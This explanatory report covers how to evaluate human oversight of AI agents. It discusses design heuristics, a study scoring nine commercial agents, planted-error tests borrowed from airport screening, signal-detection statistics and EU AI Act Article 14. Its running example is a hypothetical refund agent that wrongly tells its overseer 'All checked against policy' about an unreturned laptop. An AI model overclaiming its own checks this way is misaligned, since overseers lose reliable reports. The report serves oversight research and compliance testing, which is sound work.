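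McDermott and colleagues also include an interview with the system's users, which they call a heuristic evaluation. The interviewer asks users to rate each theme high, medium or low, and to describe what works and what is missing. For the theme of calibrated trust, the guide gives the example of a targeting system that notifies its user that it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water. This is far more useful than a phrase like "we think you'll like", because the user knows where to look more carefully.

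The researchers tried the questions in 2017 on a prototype for directing unmanned vehicles. They began with a written questionnaire, but the answers became shorter and less useful towards the end, so they recommend interviews. One gap they found was that when the automation started an operation by itself, the operation appeared in a list and the user had to find out why.

Interviewing users brings in people who know the work, whom ordinary inspections often lack. But interviews are a poor way to detect over-reliance, because someone who trusts a system too much will probably rate its support for calibrated trust highly. People also give unreliable accounts of their own checking, as the pilots in the engine-fire simulation did.

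### Four heuristics that address over-reliance

*Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023) proposed ten preliminary requirements for machines that behave more like partners than tools. In December 2025, Jalaeian and colleagues published a fuller list of 14 Joint Activity Design heuristics, based on 120 articles and intended to extend traditional usability heuristics. The list covers five abilities that a team of people and machines needs: detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting perspective and coordinating. Four of the heuristics are particularly relevant to over-reliance.

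The "minimum viable technology assertiveness" heuristic calls for caution in how strongly a system pushes information or advice on people, because a forceful system does more harm when it is wrong. The published scale has seven degrees, from doing nothing to taking over. The table applies the other six to the refund screen.

| Degree, from least to most assertive | What the technology does | Refund example |
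|---|---|---|
| Displaying | Shows information neutrally | The refunds appear beside the warehouse records |
| Highlighting | Draws attention to what it treats as important | The laptop's line is yellow |
| Recommending | Offers a suggestion, filters information or asserts a conclusion | "All checked against policy" |
| Interrupting | Requires an acknowledgement before work continues | A prompt covers the employee's other work |
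| Hard stop | Blocks work until some condition is met | The software holds the batch until the laptop arrives |
| Takeover | Acts without the user's input | The agent sends the refunds without asking |

Jalaeian and colleagues class any technology that makes an inference as at least moderately assertive, which includes every AI agent. An evaluator could use their scale to criticise "All checked against policy" for asserting a conclusion where the screen could display the evidence. But the scale doesn't show which degree of assertiveness is right. A hard stop would prevent the laptop refund, although it is more assertive than the present prompt. Removing the prompt would let the agent act alone, which is the highest degree, though it might seem less assertive because it spares the employee an interruption.

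"Defer to people" has two parts. People must be able to override the automation, and its output must not influence their judgement too much. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. This illustrates only the first part, which resembles Nielsen's "user control and freedom", because the pilots knew that something was wrong but couldn't stop it. An over-reliant person could stop the automation but sees no reason to.

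The second part is that designers should provide aids that help people "break away from the inevitable influence of automation" when it is wrong. Nielsen's ten heuristics include no equivalent. Jalaeian and colleagues don't specify what these aids should be. Cognitive forcing could be one, since it reduced acceptance of wrong advice in the experiment by Buçinca's group.

The heuristic "modulating involvement in automated systems" means that people can take a larger or smaller part in the work as circumstances require. They need both the time and the ability to step in, and their workload should not force them to rely on the automation. Evaluators can check whether people could, if necessary, do the task without making full use of the automation. The inspection therefore has to consider deadlines and staffing. A workplace that allows 30 seconds for a list that takes two minutes to read would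 fail, even with a good screen, and the evaluators would have to ask a manager about the time limit.

The heuristic "conveying system anomaly and misalignment" is the most relevant to silent errors. Under it, a display should convey how the automation's model of the world differs from the world, "even when the automated system is unaware" of the difference. Software can't flag a mistake it hasn't detected, so the practical advice is to put the system's output beside related information so that a person can spot the conflict. One of the paper's examples is an irrigation system that keeps watering during a rainy season. If its schedule appeared next to the recent rainfall, the owner could see the mistake without any error message.

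Practitioners helped refine the list in two rounds. First, eight people with one to 15 years of experience used a draft to evaluate five designs, and the researchers revised the heuristics in response to their comments. Then 13 others, with one to 25 years of experience, received training and each evaluated two technologies. They rated how well each technology followed each heuristic, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), and explained their ratings.

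These rounds helped make the heuristics clearer and more practical, but did not compare the ratings with the number of mistakes that users caught, or the findings with those from Nielsen's list. Jalaeian and colleagues call for empirical tests of whether the heuristics are useful and valid.

### Fourteen principles and nine agents

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote the list in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* specifically for AI agents and used it to score commercial products. In April 2026, they searched a large library of computing research for papers published since 2019, when Microsoft's guidelines appeared, and kept 106 of the 211 they screened. The most common specific subject was negotiation, with 14 papers, followed by education and health. Many of the studies concerned older, scripted agents, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the principles still apply because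 they reflect the relationship between people and agents rather than the technology.

They drew 15 draft principles from these papers, tried them on real agents, and then removed one because it concerned the design process, not the agent's behaviour. The table summarises the remaining 14 and gives the main results on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed).

| Stage | Principles | Results for the nine agents |
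|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Tell users what the agent can and can't do; 2. Make it only as human-like as suits the task; 3. Make clear what role it has, such as assistant or companion | Generally followed, except principle 3 (−0.67) |
| During interaction | 4. Let control shift between person and agent; 5. Show what the agent intends and why; 6. Use warmth and other social cues with care; 7. Interrupt people only when the task justifies it | Followed most consistently |
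| Over time | 8. Adjust to changes in the user's behaviour and trust; 9. Remember what the user wants and values; 10. Prevent unhealthy dependency; 11. Behave consistently | Violated most consistently, including principle 9 (−0.50) and principle 10 (−1.22) |
| When things go wrong | 12. Share the work of correcting misunderstandings; 13. Respond differently to different kinds of failure; 14. Explain mistakes and also acknowledge them | Principle 13 applied to only four agents |

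Three evaluators, apparently members of the research team, spent about 90 minutes on each agent, using it first as a new user would and then as a returning user would, and looking for examples of each principle. ChatGPT had the highest average (+1.14), followed by Claude's chat product (+0.64) and the coding agent Claude Code (+0.43). The lowest averages were for the companion service Character.ai (−0.36), the academic search engine Consensus (−0.31), the personal finance agent Pine AI (−0.25) and Ash, which offers emotional support (−0.20).

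The score of −1.22 for preventing unhealthy dependency is less relevant to automation bias than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues are chiefly worried about people who become emotionally attached to an agent or lose skills and autonomy by relying on it. An employee who approves refunds without reading them may have no attachment to the agent. The principle does overlap with automation bias in its warning against overclaiming, of which "All checked against policy" is an example.

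Other principles are more relevant to automation bias. The first is to prevent both too much and too little trust by informing users of the agent's limitations. The fourth includes shifting control between person and agent according to the risk, so that a 1,900-euro refund would receive more human attention than a 32-euro one. The eleventh puts consistency ahead of accuracy, on the grounds that people can adapt to predictable errors. For example, an overseer who knows that an agent always misreads return labels knows what to check.

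A good transparency score could even be misleading. Under the fifth principle, designers should show as much of the agent's reasoning as suits the task and the user. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that showing an agent's steps gives people useful context but can also justify over-reliance. An evaluator who sees a clear record of the agent's reasoning would probably give it +2 without knowing whether people use it to check the agent or to reassure themselves.

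Zhu and colleagues think principle 13 applied to so few agents because it is hard to see how an agent recovers from failure without deliberately causing one. Evaluations of oversight interfaces have the same problem, because evaluators can't see how an interface presents a serious mistake if the agent doesn't make one while they are using it.

### A mildly favourable score and a low catch rate

Claude Code is the only one of the nine agents that also has a published catch rate from a large test. Zhu and colleagues describe it as an agent with step-by-step user approval and gave it the third-highest average. In Anthropic's test of those approvals, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two numbers measure different things, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that the inspection missed a serious fault.

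The average of +0.43 (a total of 6 points) covers all 14 principles, most of which have little to do with approval prompts. An agent could receive the worst possible rating (−2) for the one principle that covered its prompts and still average +0.43 if the other 13 averaged about +0.62. The average is also sensitive to individual ratings. The published chart gives one evaluator's rating for each principle, and changing a single rating from +2 to −2 would reduce the average from 0.43 to 0.14.

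The catch rate, by contrast, depends on one kind of prompt and on the paid testers who answered it in an artificial environment. The inspectors may also have used a different version of the product. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most approval prompts with an automated check by default on its individual and team plans, so neither number applies to what many users see now.

Data from one product can't show whether inspection scores predict how well people oversee agents, even if the scores and catch rates are perfectly matched. Researchers would need both measures for many agents, taken under similar conditions. The Claude Code figures show only that a product can score fairly well in this kind of inspection while the people overseeing it miss most of the dangerous commands in a test. A positive average therefore doesn't give a buyer evidence that employees will supervise the agent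 well.

The low catch rate doesn't prove the inspection wrong, either. An evaluator can fairly credit Claude Code for letting people refuse a command, whether or not they refuse the right ones.

### Two of the new heuristics on the refund screen

A better list can make evaluators look for features that encourage over-reliance. Mankoff's comparison makes this plausible, and the newer lists name several such features. But no list lets evaluators observe whether overseers check the agent's work, because no one is overseeing the agent during the inspection. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they propose measuring both the features that encourage dependency, such as overclaiming and flattery, and instances of "inappropriate user reliance". Finding those instances requires studying users.

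Suppose an evaluator applies "conveying system anomaly and misalignment" to the refund screen. The agent has concluded that the laptop is back, but the warehouse record shows only that the customer has a return label. Under this heuristic, the evaluator looks for both facts side by side. The first screen shows only the agent's conclusion, and the details page shows only a code. The evaluator reports that an employee can't easily compare the two and recommends a line such as "Agent: returned. Warehouse: not received."

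This is a better finding than Nielsen's heuristics would normally produce. An evaluator applying "Match between system and the real world" would have put LBL into plain words, but the heuristic would not have led them to put the agent's belief next to the evidence against it. This comparison also doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own mistake. Two evaluators could easily agree on whether both facts are on the screen, so the rating is likely to be reliable. The comparison would also help with other errors, such as a refund to the wrong customer, if the screen showed the name on the order beside the name on the payment. The designers would still have to choose which records to display, and might leave out the one that matters.

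The finding under "Defer to people" is less certain. The evaluator would probably object that the employee sees "All checked against policy" before any evidence and that Approve is already highlighted. Both could influence the employee's judgement. The shop could remove the sentence and the highlighting, show the evidence first, and have the employee mark any doubtful refund before the agent's verdict appears. An evaluator could see all of these changes and give the new screen 5 out of 5.

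However, the heuristic is about whether the agent influences people too much, which depends on what those people do. If two shops installed the same improved screen, it would receive 5 out of 5 in both, even if their employees used it differently. In one shop, employees might compare the columns and reject 70% of the wrong refunds. In the other, employees might have seen hundreds of batches in which everything matched, so they mark nothing as doubtful, press Approve and catch 10%.

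Watching the employees would help but might not be enough. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between perceived oversight (how well people think they have checked), behavioural oversight (what they do to check) and effective oversight (whether the checking works). Their participants ran tests and inspected the coding agent's output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. An employee could likewise spend two minutes scrolling through the refunds and never compare the agent's conclusion with the warehouse record. An evaluator can confirm that both are on the screen, and an observer can see the employee scroll past them, but neither can tell from this alone whether the employee would notice a conflict.

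## Testing scrutiny directly with planted errors

A shop can use a planted-error test to find out whether an employee would notice a conflict between the agent's conclusion and the warehouse record. The shop puts refunds it knows to be wrong among the employee's normal work and counts how many the employee catches. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors "canaries" and suggest that an employee who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

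### The precedent in airport screening

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise hardly ever see one. Regulations in many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

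*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), presents the airport system as a model for overseeing automated decisions. The planted threats appear at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one.

The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because a screener's job is to look for threats, whereas an agent's overseer is often also the person who wants the task finished. A planted refund would also send real money unless the software stopped it, while an X-ray image of a gun is harmless.

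### Planning a test of the refund screen

The shop first needs some wrong refunds to plant. The agent's own past mistakes are the best source, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, as would a refund of 19,000 euros for a pair of socks. The mistakes should also vary, so one refund might be for a laptop that was never returned and another might go to the wrong customer. Employees must be able to find each mistake from the information they have, or the test will measure missing information instead of scrutiny.

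The rest of the work should resemble a normal shift, with the usual number of refunds, time limits and interruptions. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, recommends a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, but only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real mistake. Employees in a test environment know that no customer is waiting, so planting errors in live batches would reveal more about their everyday behaviour. The software would then have to block every planted refund, even if an employee approved it.

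Employees should not know that the test measures how carefully they check, since they would probably check more carefully if they did. The manager could tell them that some batches over the next few months will be part of a trial of the screen, and explain the rest afterwards. Complete secrecy would be more realistic but unfair to employees, whose work the shop is recording.

To find out whether attention fades, the shop randomly assigns each employee to receive a planted error either early, say in the third batch, or late, in the sixtieth. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, which the groups in Anthropic's test of permission prompts may not have been. Giving every employee both errors would require fewer people, but someone who catches the first may be more suspicious afterward.

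The shop also counts the correct refunds that employees reject. Otherwise, an employee who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

In a debriefing after the test, the manager reveals the planted errors and asks people why they approved batches containing them. They may not have opened the list, may have read it without noticing the mistake, or may have noticed it but approved the batch because they suspected a test. These cases need different remedies. People's accounts of their own checking are unreliable, so the shop should compare them with its log of which pages each person opened. The manager can also explain that the agent makes fewer mistakes than the test suggested.

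### Why the catch rate alone misleads

Suppose overseer A catches 14 of 100 wrong actions and rejects 3 of 100 sound ones, while overseer B catches 60 of 100 wrong actions but rejects 45 of 100 sound ones. B's catch rate is more than four times A's, but that overstates how much better B's judgement is. Rejecting 45% of all actions at random would catch 45 of the wrong ones, so B's judgement adds only 15 catches.

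Signal detection theory separates how well people tell right from wrong from how readily they object. It assumes that each action arouses some degree of suspicion and that the overseer rejects the action if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong actions arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap. The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

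d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-rejection rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its middle. The calculations are:

A: z(0.14) − z(0.03) = −1.08 − (−1.88) = 0.80

B: z(0.60) − z(0.45) = 0.25 − (−0.13) = 0.38.

Someone who rejected actions at random would score 0. On this measure, B catches more wrong actions than A because of a lower threshold for objecting, but is worse at telling wrong actions from sound ones.

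The result depends on the assumption that suspicion varies equally for sound and wrong actions. Wrong actions may vary more, since some are glaring and others almost invisible. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports that screeners' d′ fell when researchers told them to reject bags more readily, although the instruction should not have made them worse at recognising threats. An alternative measure, d_a, did not fall. It allows for unequal variation:

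d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(wrong-rejection rate)].

Here s is the standard deviation of suspicion for sound actions divided by the standard deviation for wrong actions. If s is 1, d_a equals d′. With s at 0.6, the value that suited the baggage screeners, A scores about 0.06 and B about 0.40, which reverses their order under d′. Nobody knows the right value for refunds, so the shop should not rank two people with such different thresholds by d′ alone. It could estimate s by asking employees how confident they are in each decision, or compare screens on which employees reject similar shares of sound refunds.

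| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions caught | 14% | 60% |
| Sound actions rejected | 3% | 45% |
| d′ | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| d_a, if s = 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Wrong actions caught in 10,000, if 100 are wrong | 14 | 60 |
| Sound actions rejected in the same 10,000 | 297 | 4,455 |

Neither measure shows which overseer the shop should prefer, because that also depends on what each kind of error costs. In the last two rows of the table, B catches 46 more wrong actions than A and rejects 4,158 more sound ones, or about 90 for each extra catch. If an unnecessary rejection costs 5 euros in staff time and delay, B is better only when a wrong refund would cost the shop more than about 450 euros. The shop would therefore prefer B for laptop refunds and A for 32-euro refunds.

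Rewarding employees only for catching errors would encourage them to behave like B and discount the AI's output too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) warns that measures against automation bias can have this effect. Discounting the output too much can be costly for the company and harmful to the people affected by the decisions.

### How many people the test needs

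A planted-error test needs far more people than an inspection. Suppose a company wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, the size of the decline in Anthropic's test. One group of people receives a single planted error early and another group receives one late. The standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

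The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.17 and p₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1886 / 0.0144, or about 103 people in each group, compared with three to five evaluators for an inspection. Detecting a smaller relative change takes more people. A company would need about 385 in each group to show that a redesign had raised the catch rate from 50% to 60%.

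Planting several errors for each person reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because a careless person tends to miss all of them. If each person receives five errors and the correlation between that person's results is 0.2, each group needs about 37 people, compared with 21 if the results were uncorrelated. The extra errors also make the agent's mistakes look more common than they are.

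A small company can still learn from a planted error. If only three of 20 employees catch it, the catch rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 36%. That range is too wide to compare two designs, but the result is strong evidence that employees miss most errors of this kind with the current screen and working conditions.

### Rare errors and observed employees

Planted errors are usually more common than real ones, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

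The refund shop has one batch a day, so planting an error in one batch in a hundred would produce only two or three errors a year. The shop will probably have to plant them more often and accept a measured catch rate that is too high. If employees catch 80% of errors when one batch in ten is wrong, they may catch far fewer when it is one in a thousand. A bad result is more informative than a good one, since employees who miss most errors when they are common are unlikely to do better when they are rare.

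People may also behave differently because they know someone is recording them. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, filming changed how readily people reported a target, but its effect on d′ fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). If overseers react similarly, recording their work would distort the catch rate more than their ability to tell correct work from errors. Making targets rare has a partly similar effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people found fewer targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did, but also raised fewer false alarms. This is another reason to count wrong rejections.

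EDPS argues that planted threats also keep people alert, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one research group to help people find rare targets. Only adding short periods with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A shop that wants to prevent losses might therefore do better to pay a second employee to check large refunds, and to use planted errors mainly for measurement.

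A harder limitation is that the tester has to know the right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that users may rely on one part while rejecting another. A refund for a missing laptop is clearly wrong, but the statistics tutors had no agreed standard for a bad answer.

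### Viewing time and other signs of checking

Monitoring employees' ordinary behaviour costs less than planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't increase for more complicated work. Companies can also track whether employees disagree with the agent less often as they tire, and whether they ask for more evidence when more is at stake.

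Viewing time is better evidence that an employee skipped a check than that they did one. Nobody can compare 41 refunds with the warehouse records in three seconds, so an employee who approves them that quickly did not check them all. If the approval comes after two minutes, we know only that the page was open that long. The employee may have read the list, read the wrong part of it, or answered the phone.

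Opening the warehouse record for a 1,900-euro refund is a better sign, because the employee has at least seen the evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly recommend tracking whether people click on an AI's sources. They suggest that high reliance with little verification may indicate over-reliance.

High agreement with a system is as ambiguous as the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Planted errors can help show whether such a figure reflects too much trust or good recommendations, because the tester knows which recommendations the user should reject.

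Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If the shop required two minutes per batch, some employees would keep the page open for two minutes and do something else. Reporting only team-wide results would reduce this incentive, but the shop could no longer identify individuals who need help.

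### Inspecting first, then testing

It makes sense to inspect the screen before testing the people who use it, because an inspection takes little effort and can remove obstacles that would make the test hard to interpret. If employees miss the laptop refund on a screen that shows only the code LBL, the shop can't tell whether they skipped the list or misread the code. After the evaluators' repairs, a missed refund is more likely to mean that employees didn't check carefully.

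The shop can then measure the two parts of the catch rate, looking and noticing, separately. It tells one group of employees that a refund in the batch is wrong and asks them to find it. Another group receives the same batch during normal work, without a warning. Suppose 90% of the first group find the wrong refund and 12% of the second group reject it. Dividing 0.12 by 0.90 suggests that about 13% of the second group looked. This is probably an underestimate, because people who know there is a mistake search harder than those making a routine check. The shop's log of who opened the list would help to correct the estimate.

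The shop could use these results to decide what to change. If only 30% of the first group had found the mistake, the screen would need more work, and another inspection might help. If 90% had found it, better wording would help little, and the shop would do better to give employees more time, show them fewer batches that need approval, or have them record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

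The shop should retest after each redesign. Magentic-UI's redesigned trace, for example, left the catch rate unchanged and made people more confident in their wrong approvals. The shop should also retest when the agent is updated, because the new version may make different mistakes. Each test should use different errors so that nobody recognises the old ones. Few companies could recruit 206 people each time, but they could run a small test after minor changes to rule out a very low catch rate and keep the large test for a major redesign.

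### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Companies that sell or use "high-risk" AI systems in the European Union will also have legal reasons to examine over-reliance, under Article 14 of the AI Act. These systems include some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. An agent that shortlists job applicants would probably be covered, but the refund agent probably wouldn't.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The company that supplies the system (the provider) must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the article calls automation bias. All of this applies "as appropriate and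 proportionate". Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028.

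An inspection report could support part of a company's case. Evaluators can confirm that a screen has a working stop button, lets overseers reject an output, explains the system's known limits and warns about automation bias. If the law required only that someone inform overseers of the bias, checking for the warning might be enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading and argue that the article makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider must find out whether its measures raise awareness and should aim to reduce automation bias itself. Their argument is persuasive because a warning that changes nobody's behaviour would hardly make oversight effective. But the article refers to awareness and sets no minimum catch rate, so a court could require less.

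Proving a violation would also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision rarely demonstrates bias, and they expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. Records of planted-error tests would be better evidence than time stamps because they cover many decisions with known right answers.

Article 14 addresses the provider, but the company that uses the system controls workload and training. Article 26 requires that company to assign competent overseers and support them. AESIA's guide recommends a similar division of responsibility, in which the provider builds the forced error mode and the company using the system runs the tests before release and as training. The guide isn't legally binding, and a provider could comply with Article 14 in another way.

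*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests of oversight. Checklists are efficient, but a company can complete one without knowing whether its overseers catch errors. Empirical tests can show this, but they require expertise and money that small businesses may lack, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test when the checklist result isn't clear enough. Heuristic evaluation has the same weakness as a checklist, so an inspection report alone would probably not show that overseers can resist automation bias. For a hiring agent, the provider could submit the inspection report as evidence about the controls and add a test in which recruiters review a shortlist that wrongly excludes a qualified applicant.
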